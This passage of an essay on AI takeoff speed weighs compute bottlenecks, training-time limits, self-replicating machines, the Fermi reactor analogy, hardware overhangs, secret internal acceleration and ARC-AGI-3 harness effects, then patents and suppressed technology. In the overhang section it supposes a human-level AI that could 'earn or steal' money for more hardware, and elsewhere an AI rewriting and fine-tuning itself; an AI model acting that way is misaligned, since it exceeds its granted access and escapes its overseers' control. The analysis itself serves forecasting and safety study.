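If the company uses the whole gain for speed, its runs soon take minutes, but its models don't improve through greater effective compute. They could still improve in other ways, and more efficient methods might let the company run more copies of them. If it uses the whole gain for ability, its models improve as much as possible from one run to the next, but every run takes three months. If it splits the gain evenly, the eighth run would take about 41 minutes and use about 3,200 times as much effective compute as the first, slightly more than the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

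The reply by Eth and Davidson therefore refutes the claim that training must always take months. But it still requires the first few months, and it assumes that somebody finds the next tenfold improvement as soon as each run ends. Chan and colleagues report that efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months, a pace at which a tenfold gain takes about 15 months. In the example, researchers would have to find the first tenfold gain within 90 days and the sixth within about seven hours. Whether a growing AI workforce could do that depends on the loop strength and on how much computing power its experiments need.

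### Waiting for experiments

An AI researcher that thinks of a thousand ideas in a minute still has to find out which ones work. This usually means training models with and without each idea and comparing the results, so researchers compete for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to what extent more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

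Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. A growing AI workforce can make up for a fixed supply of chips if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion too.

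They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two models. The first counts the total computing power available for research. Over the period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries and companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, thinking can replace computing power fairly easily.

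The second model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each unit of computing power got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

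Neither number is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

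The reasoning behind the second model is more useful than its estimate. Eth and Davidson point out that better methods reduce the compute an experiment needs. But if the company also uses those methods to train a more capable leading model, an experiment at close to that model's scale needs as much compute as before. Researchers can then run more experiments only by making them smaller relative to the leading model.

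Researchers can sometimes learn about large models from much smaller ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. If a company's research compute were a third of its training compute, it could run only a third of a full-scale experiment a year, or about 333 experiments at a thousandth of full scale. That is less than one a day, shared among what might be millions of AI researchers. They could make better use of each experiment, for example by catching errors before it began or stopping it once the result was clear. But for the number of experiments to keep rising, they would have to learn from ever smaller ones. A single improvement in how well they generalise from small tests would bring a one-time gain but no lasting acceleration.

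Eth and Davidson guess that doubling all past research on AI software currently brings between one and four doublings of software ability. With a fixed supply of chips, they account for the problem by lowering this to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both an explosion and a slowdown. Some more recent work does not account for it. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can take over from human researchers, but not when a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop the explosion.

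### Improvements that small tests miss

Researchers can keep rounds short by running small experiments, but the results may be misleading about the improvements that matter most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where past gains in efficiency came from. Earlier research had estimated that methods for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known innovations from those years, and found that together the innovations improved efficiency less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

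Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The biggest single advance was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that took more computing power to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that with the computing power typical of notable AI models in 2023, even an early transformer would be about 350 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data also helped more at larger scales. These two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, or roughly ten of about twelve doublings.

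The extrapolation is long. Their largest models had 29 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than commercial models, and a small error in the measured trend would make a big difference at the scale of 2023. They also left out most of the methods developers apply after the main training run, including reinforcement learning, which has since become so important.

If they are right, an AI that tested its ideas only on models it could train in minutes might have rejected the transformer, or at least badly underrated it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. A company with a fixed but very large supply of chips could still benefit from such a method, but to discover that it worked, the company might have to tie up a large part of those chips for days or weeks, and do the same for methods that failed.

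### Delays between chips

A company might not be able to finish a large training run in an hour, however many chips it has, because some of the work has to happen in order. The training program adjusts the model's numbers after each batch of text, and it can't start on the next batch until the adjustment is finished. Within each step, the data also pass through the model's layers one after another and then back again.

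Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how fast a model could be trained. They assume that each operation takes at least nine microseconds, including the time to start it on a chip and send signals between chips. In their simplified design, a model with 100 layers needs 400 such operations in sequence for every training step, so each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The company therefore can't do more than a million steps an hour, no matter how many chips it has. With about four million tokens in each batch, it could process four trillion tokens in an hour. By the usual rule for balancing data and model size, that is enough to train a model with about 200 billion adjustable numbers.

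That would be a large model, but the limit falls quickly as runs get shorter. Halving the time halves the amount of text a company can process, and the model should also be half as large, so the amount of computing falls to a quarter. The table extends their formula to shorter runs, with the batch size and number of layers unchanged.

| Length of run | Largest possible run, compared with the largest before late 2024 |
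|---|---|
| 3 months | about 200,000 times as large |
| 100 hours | about 500 times |
| 1 day | about 30 times |
| 1 hour | about 1/20 |
| 1 minute | about 1/75,000 |

The largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If that continued, they would be nearly 20 times as large by late 2026, and a run of that size could not finish in much less than a day, however many chips it used.

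A company that kept the same chips but used better methods to shorten its runs would reach the limit later, because each run would also need less computing. Starting from a 90-day run of the size projected for 2026, it would reach the limit when its runs took about ten minutes. By the same kind of calculation, chips of the type Nvidia sold in 2024 would start to spend much of their time waiting for data long before that, once runs took less than about a week. The company could still shorten its runs, but it would get less work out of each chip.

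Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. A hundredfold error would change the ten-minute estimate to about six seconds or 17 hours. Faster connections, models with fewer, wider layers, or methods that learn well from larger batches would allow shorter runs. Communication delay is therefore a strong objection to large training runs lasting minutes, but a much weaker one to runs lasting hours.

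### Machines that copy themselves

Chip factories take years to build because people assemble them from parts made by many suppliers. If AI could design machines that made copies of themselves, the number of machines could keep doubling without waiting for builders or suppliers. The best-known calculation of how fast this might go is in the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler imagined a microscopic replicator made of a billion atoms, which he considered a generous allowance. If it could place a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

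Ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, which would turn one replicator into about 68.7 billion. An article in the computer magazine Compute! (1987) repeated the calculation and added that after a couple of days the replicators would outweigh the solar system. The arithmetic is right. If the average atom weighs as much as a carbon atom, the replicators would together weigh only about a milligram after ten hours, but a tonne after about 18 hours, as much as the Earth after 38, and as much as the solar system after 43.

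Growth like this depends on an unlimited supply of material within easy reach. Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and a kilogram of usable material in that bottle would run out after about 15 hours. Replicators with half the Earth's mass would have to reach and rebuild the other half in under 17 minutes to double again. Drexler compared his replicator's speed to that of a bacterium in good conditions. Bacteria have been able to multiply rapidly for billions of years, but they haven't consumed the planet because they run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten.

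Drexler also warned that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a 2000 paper by Robert Freitas, was an early attempt to quantify this danger. Heat is one of the limits. The world contains roughly a trillion tonnes of living matter, not counting water, and burning a kilogram of it releases about 18 million joules. If replicators converted all of it within a day and released as much heat per kilogram as burning does, they would heat the Earth about twice as much as a day's sunlight does.

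Heat would be a problem on a small scale too. If building a kilogram of replicators released the same 18 million joules, the last doubling in Drexler's one-kilogram bottle would give off about nine kilowatts, enough to bring a litre of cold water to the boil in well under a minute. Replicators that wasted less energy could work faster without overheating, but a large mass of them would still need cooling. Raw materials would also be a limit, because machines made mostly of carbon could make little use of ordinary rock, which is largely oxygen, silicon and metals.

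These limits rule out turning the whole world into machines within hours, but they would still allow a well-supplied, well-cooled factory to make a few tonnes of them in a day or two. Nobody has built Drexler's replicator, though, and its speed of a million atoms a second is an assumption. The design work would need its own physical experiments, and somebody would have to build the first replicator with existing tools.

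Davidson and colleagues use fruit flies as a more modest example. In warm conditions a fly grows from egg to adult in about a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could in principle become about 200 adults in eight days. The number of flies, and with it the amount of fly brain, would double about every 29 hours. This shows that one kind of computer, a brain, can be reproduced in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and a chip that can may take longer to make. If machines could reproduce as fast as flies, the physical world might change within weeks or months of their invention, but hours would still be too short.

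### What could still happen within hours

One remaining route to a takeoff within hours is to improve a model without retraining it from scratch. An AI could rewrite its own instructions and scaffolding, fine-tune itself briefly, or find a way to run on less compute so that it could think for longer. None of this needs new chips or a long training run. If the gains multiplied, two 30-fold gains, or four or five 5-fold gains, would roughly equal the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

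The gains may not multiply so neatly. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the training improvements they had tested, they got a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. That result may not carry over to changes made after training, but many of those changes help only with particular kinds of task. Testing can also be slow. If a project takes an AI ten hours, testing whether a new version is better at such projects means letting it work for ten hours. An AI could test many versions at the same time, but to build each version on the results of the last, it would have to wait for each test to finish.

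So a takeoff of this kind is possible only if existing models are already close to being far more capable than people and mainly need better ways of using what they have learned. Nobody has shown this of any model, but it is hard to rule out because developers keep finding large improvements of this sort in models they have already trained.

A large jump within days could also come at the end of a longer process. In the example where a company splits each tenfold gain evenly between speed and ability, the first three runs take about 127 days, and all later runs combined take about 100 hours. If communication delays kept runs from getting much shorter than ten minutes, six more runs would fit into those hours, and effective compute would grow a thousandfold. That is about the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and it would take about four days. It would follow four months in which people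 inside the company, at least, could see training runs getting shorter.

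## Whether the start would be sudden

A takeoff can be fast without starting suddenly. A company whose training runs kept getting shorter would have months of warning before the four days in which it progressed fastest. For Vinge, a hard takeoff must be short and begin "without obvious precursors". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that a gradual approach leaves time to test AI systems slightly below human ability and to get governments involved, while a sudden one gives little warning.

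A takeoff could start without warning for several reasons. AI could behave differently once it crosses some threshold, researchers could discover a better algorithm when a large stock of chips is already available to run it, or a company could keep the early stages secret.

### The first nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky's main example of a threshold is Fermi's 1942 reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. After a hundred generations, 1,000 initial splits lead to about 366 splits per generation if the factor is 0.99, and about 2,700 if it is 1.01.

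In his 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky grants that one might expect a repeating cycle to behave smoothly, and that in one sense it does. Fermi's team changed the factor smoothly by adding bricks or pulling out a wooden plank covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. But the radioactivity levelled off after each change while the factor was below 1, and kept climbing once it was above 1. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that experience with smaller piles would have been a poor guide to this one. Fermi announced beforehand which movement of the plank would start the climb. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before he shut the reactor down.

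He had time to do so because the fragments of split atoms release a few neutrons late, up to a minute or so after the split. The reactor's factor was 1.0006 with these delayed neutrons and about 0.994 without them, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. At 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, and the delayed neutrons stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second. If the factor had been about 0.65% higher, the reaction could have grown without them, and the 14 doublings would have taken a second or two.

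Fermi's understanding was imperfect. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Henry Smyth's official history from 1945, the pile worked when it was only partly complete, which showed that the team's earlier calculations had put the factor too low. The team took measurements during construction. If it had relied on the calculations and built the whole design before testing it, it could have passed the threshold without knowing.

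### How far the comparison goes

The Chicago reactor shows that a small, smooth change in a feedback loop can completely change the result, and that a nearly critical system may come only shortly before a critical one. Christiano is right that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first, but in Chicago that version was the same pile earlier that day, and it had no practical use.

It can also be possible to detect a threshold before reaching it. Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, and a pile below the threshold multiplies the number of splits by 1 divided by the difference between 1 and the factor. The result is 10 at a factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so anyone who measures it can tell that the threshold is near. The same formula applies to Naam's simple model of AI research, in which outside investment that improves AI by 1% brings a total gain of 1.25% at a loop strength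 of 0.2, 2% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.9. Physicists can measure a pile's response within minutes, but an AI company may have to wait months to see the full effect of an investment, and by then the loop may have become stronger.

Ord takes the term "generation time" partly from nuclear physics, and notes that one trip around many of AI's feedback loops could take months or years. Even if each round improved AI far more than 0.06%, the process would be much slower than the chain reaction in Chicago. Improvements to AI also probably get harder to find as they accumulate, which isn't true of neutrons in a pile. Fermi's team could measure the strength of their pile's feedback to within a few parts in ten thousand, but current estimates for AI's feedback loop differ severalfold.

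Crossing the threshold might also be hard to notice at first. AI progress continues below the threshold because companies keep adding people and chips, whereas the pile leveled off. If software efficiency took 137 days to double, which is about today's pace, and the loop strength were then 1.01 with no further growth in people or chips, the next doubling would take about 136 days. For the start to be sudden, something would have to raise the loop strength well above 1 in a single step, or make the rounds much shorter.

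AI might take off suddenly when it gains a missing ability. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the same supplement, suggests that human intelligence may have needed several abilities to each be good enough, and that AI could jump in the same way once the last one "clicks into place". It gives long-term memory and continuous learning as examples of what might be missing. This fits the arithmetic of weak links, in which the last tasks an AI can't do limit the whole speed-up. But people can partly make up for a missing ability, for example by keeping notes for an AI that forgets, so some of the benefit may come before AI gains the ability.

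Rounds of AI improvement could shorten suddenly if progress stopped depending on training new models, which takes months. A company can test some changes to an existing model within a day, but as long as progress needs both, the training runs limit the pace. If the quick changes became enough to sustain the acceleration on their own, the pace could go from months to days even though the loop as a whole had become only slightly stronger. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction speeds up sharply once it no longer needs delayed neutrons to sustain itself. Nobody knows how close AI is to such a point, or whether one exists.

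### Chips waiting for a better algorithm

An overhang is a stock of existing resources that a breakthrough could put to use at once. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million AI researchers, and then finds a method that needs only a tenth as much computing power for each. It can run ten million as soon as it installs the new software, without waiting for more chips.

Bostrom's reasons for expecting an AI to improve quickly at human level include two overhangs, the texts it could read and the hardware its developers could buy. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who ran an online reading group on his book, objected that developers would probably have used these resources before the AI reached human level. An AI that reads extremely fast would presumably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well. If extra hardware was cheap and useful, the developers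 would already have bought it. She added that overhangs are one-off gains in any case.

One reply in the reading group was that a less capable AI might be unable to use a resource at all. A system that can't understand books gets nothing from a library, however long it has had access to one. This is reasonable, but anyone who argues this way must also explain why the ability to understand books would appear suddenly. Another reply was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware, which would make a much bigger difference to a few people in a basement than to a huge government project.

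Grace's objection has become stronger since she made it. Developers already train their models on a large part of the text people have published, and leading companies already use hundreds of thousands of chips. If a company used a quarter of its chips for research, moving the rest over from serving customers would only quadruple its research computing. That is two doublings, while a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 takes roughly ten.

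But using chips heavily doesn't remove the kind of overhang in the first example. A company that runs more chips gains more from an algorithm that uses them better. A single method that brought a tenfold gain in efficiency would deliver the equivalent of about 15 months of progress at the current pace as soon as the company could install it. This would be a one-time gain, although a pause in AI development could create a new overhang by letting unused computing power accumulate. The transformer may have brought more than a tenfold gain, but three years passed between its publication in 2017 and GPT-3, partly because developers had to learn how to use it at scale and get enough chips. A company that found a comparable method now would already have the chips.

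### Progress behind closed doors

A takeoff could also surprise most people because they couldn't see it start. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The paper found that researchers at leading companies often use new models for AI research before the public can use them. If research accelerates, the gap between public and internal systems may widen. In the extreme case, research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act in the outside world.

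The gap can widen even if companies don't become more secretive. Suppose the public always gets a model three months after the company starts using it. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the company is ahead by a factor of about 1.6. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the delay stays the same, those three months contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the company is ahead by a factor of about 100.

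The workshop's participants disagreed about how likely such an acceleration is, but most thought it possible and worth preparing for. Toner and colleagues warn that better data might not settle the disagreement, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can interpret the same evidence differently. Outsiders also depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. METR could measure Anthropic's recent acceleration as well as it did only because the company gave it access to internal data.

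Secrecy has limits too. Thousands of people work at the leading companies, and a company that took most of its chips away from paying customers would probably have to raise prices or ration its services. Outsiders might notice these signs without being able to interpret them. Even if outsiders had no warning, people inside the company could have months of it, though that may make little difference if they told no one else.

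### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends in technology, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building. For each new record, the researchers extended the previous trend and calculated how many years early the record had come. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five, so it would be 95 years early.

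They counted 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, of which 39 were equal to at least a hundred years. Many of the earlier trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much. Only 14 of the 39 larger jumps clearly broke with the past, and ten events caused those 14.

| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
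| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of the longest span | More than 100 |
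| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |

These large, clear jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each trend. That rate is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The two AI trends they examined, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years, although the earlier data for image recognition covered only two years.

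The study's findings don't rule out sudden change in AI, because the study measures jumps in years of earlier progress and AI has been improving very quickly. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a ten-year jump would make AI about 100 million times as efficient. A thousandfold jump, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, would equal less than four years of progress, so it wouldn't count as a ten-year jump.

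### What the jumps had in common

Several of the biggest jumps happened when a technology became good enough in one respect for its other strengths to matter. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed that the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes got that range in 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing jumped in a single day after sixteen years of fairly steady improvement in aeroplanes.

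Missiles had even less room for a gradual start. To coast across the Atlantic, a missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft in the earlier record reached 288 knots. The first missile to make the crossing therefore had to break the record by an enormous margin. Grace argues that someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump, so although it was abrupt, it didn't have to be a surprise. Automated AI research could start similarly if AI has to be reliable enough to finish whole projects before its speed and numbers help much. Anyone trying to predict that start would have to track AI's reliability, because the overall pace of research might change little until late.

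Jumps were also much more common in particular features of products than in measures of how useful the products were. Trends in product features, such as a ship's size, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the others. The *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy for their weight, but there is no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to blow things up. An AI could likewise make a large jump in one ability without suddenly becoming much more useful overall.

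Grace found that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a sudden leap in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

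The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a jump depends on what people expected. Compared with steady or exponential growth in ship size, it was about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been following an accelerating curve that pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Someone who extended that curve would have been much less surprised by the ship but badly wrong about what followed, because by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

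### Steady indices and sudden test scores

Recent AI progress looks smooth or sudden depending on the measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent trend at 14 points a year, so Astra arrived less than two months ahead of the trend.

ARC-AGI-3, a single test from the non-profit ARC Prize, gives a very different impression. An AI has to work out the rules and aim of unfamiliar games without instructions, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra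 and called it a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do.

Many news reports gave Astra's score as 99.9%, which came from a different test set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that it is unfair to compare this figure with Sol's 7.8%. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI designed it to. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% in the standard one.

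A score can leap like this even when the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose an AI must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 50% of the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it completes about 11% of attempts, at 95% about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. An index of many tests hides most such leaps because they happen at different times. It can also hide an important one, such as a leap in an ability that had been the bottleneck in AI research.

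The smooth index is good evidence against a sudden jump in everything at once, but weaker evidence against a sudden start to automated research. AI research involves many kinds of work, from choosing hypotheses to fixing bugs, and AI will probably get good at them at different times. Its contribution should therefore grow gradually until only a few obstacles remain. Removing the last of them could quickly make a large difference.

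ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could solve its games would need many more actions than people. Within six months of the test's release, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels when run with the harness that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most research, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

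Earlier models probably had some of that ability already, but their scores didn't show it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest records when the history got too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect for the company's own harness, from 30.16% to 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product. OpenAI also has an interest in higher scores, though ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way. Better memory is one of the missing abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement suggests could suddenly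 "click", and here part of it came from changing two settings. Anyone judging Sol by its official score would have had little warning of what it could already do.

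## How far patents, secrecy and company interests hold technology back

A company can know how to improve a technology and still not do so, because someone else owns the rights to part of the technology or because the improvement would hurt the company's own business.

### How a patent can slow later work or speed it up

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of the application. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. The prospect of 20 years without competition encourages people to invent, and the published design can teach others. But if each improvement builds on the last, the owner of a patent on an early step can block all the later ones.

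*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) uses a simple model to show that a patent can help or hinder improvements to the invention it covers. Suppose either of two companies could develop an improvement worth $100 million at a cost of $90 million. If both develop it, each has an even chance of winning the patent on it, so each loses $40 million on average. Each may therefore hold back in case the other goes ahead. In the model, each goes ahead only 20% of the time, so there is a 64% chance that neither does. The owner of a patent on the original invention could prevent this by licensing it to just one of the companies.

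The patent does harm when its owner doesn't know what the improvement is worth. Suppose the two companies know its value, but the owner knows only that it is equally likely to be $100 million or $170 million. A company will always accept a price of $10 million, but will accept $80 million only if the improvement is worth $170 million. The owner earns more on average by asking for $80 million, so the improvement happens half the time, compared with 68% of the time without the patent.

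Licensing also gets harder when a product needs permission from many owners. If a device uses 20 patented parts and each owner wants 4% of the revenue, royalties take 80% of it. A company is in a much stronger position to negotiate a licence before it starts work, when it can threaten to walk away, than after it has spent its research budget. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) cites a finding that companies in chemicals and pharmaceuticals agreed only 23% of their licences in advance.

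### Evidence from the human genome

Williams measured the effect of such restrictions by studying the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its data online within 24 hours. Its private competitor, Celera, published a draft genome in 2001 but required users to accept its terms. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on it. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access even though they knew the data would soon be free.

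Celera's restrictions covered 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

The restrictions probably don't explain all of this gap, because the public project deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year of its release. Scientists were soon publishing at about the same rate on both groups. But for years they knew less about how the genes in the second group affected people's health and other traits, and the results are consistent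 with a permanent loss of one year of research. Across her tests, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

Celera may still have sped up the sequencing of the human genome. The public project moved its planned finish from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans in 1998, and many observers credited the competition. If they were right, Celera's pursuit of profit brought the whole genome forward by about two years, although it also held back research on 6% of the genes for up to two years.

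Celera's restrictions were contracts, not patents, and the difference seems to matter. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams studied gene patents and found no sizeable effect on later research. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so an application's success depends partly on luck.

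One plausible explanation is that anyone can read a patent and start work without asking its owner, whereas nobody could see Celera's data without first accepting its terms. An earlier study that Williams cites fits this explanation. When restrictions ended on some genetically engineered mice that the chemical company DuPont held the rights to, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to papers on other mice. Researchers needed the mice themselves, not just a published description of them.

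### Evidence from patents that courts struck down

Galasso and Schankerman studied the effects of losing a patent, using 1,357 decisions on patent validity made between 1983 and 2008 by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. Simply comparing patents that survived with patents that didn't would be misleading, because valuable technologies attract both follow-on research and expensive lawyers. But a computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and individual judges voted against patents between 24.4% and 76.2% of the time. If judges voted independently, a panel of three judges at the low end would strike down about 15% of patents, and a panel at the high end about 86%. This random variation let Galasso and Schankerman separate the effect of losing a patent from the qualities of the invention.

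On average, a court's decision to strike down a patent increased later citations to it by about 50%. Inventors still have to cite relevant patents that have been struck down, so citations are a reasonable, though imperfect, measure of later work. The effect varied widely between fields.

| Field | Increase in later citations when a patent falls |
|---|---|
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | 320% |
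| Electronics | 203% |
| Computers and communications | 178% |
| Drugs, chemicals and mechanical technology | None detectable |

The figure for electronics is the least certain, because the effect wasn't statistically significant when Galasso and Schankerman analysed that field separately. In the three fields at the top of the table, a product typically combines many patented parts with different owners, whereas a drug usually depends on only a few patents. The increase came entirely from patents that large companies had owned, and mostly consisted of more small companies building on them. This suggests that licensing fails mainly when a small inventor has to deal with a large owner.

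These results can be reconciled with the lack of an effect from gene patents. Only about 0.05% of US patents reach this court, and those are unusually valuable. Even among them, most had no detectable effect on later work, and a small minority account for the average effect. Gene patents could easily have done little harm while a few computing patents did a lot. AI is in the kind of field where patents have blocked the most work, so patents could in principle slow it considerably.

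### Companies that hold back technology

A company can also suppress its own inventions. In the 1930s, Clarence Hickman of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, built a device that recorded sound magnetically. AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic recording. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes the historian Mark Clark, who found Hickman's notebook in the company archives: AT&T also "actively discouraged its development and use by others". According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, internal memoranda show that AT&T considered magnetic tape and the telephone incompatible. Managers feared that people would use the telephone less if they might be recorded.

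Hickman's work stayed hidden for the sixty years mentioned in Gizmodo's title, but the technology itself was delayed for much less time. German engineers kept developing magnetic tape, which Americans imported after the Second World War. The first magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953. AT&T probably delayed some uses of magnetic recording in the United States by up to two decades, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from working on it.

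In 1956, three years after those answering machines appeared, AT&T settled a seven-year-old antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of other industries. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, estimate that other companies' follow-on inventions increased by 17% over the next five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

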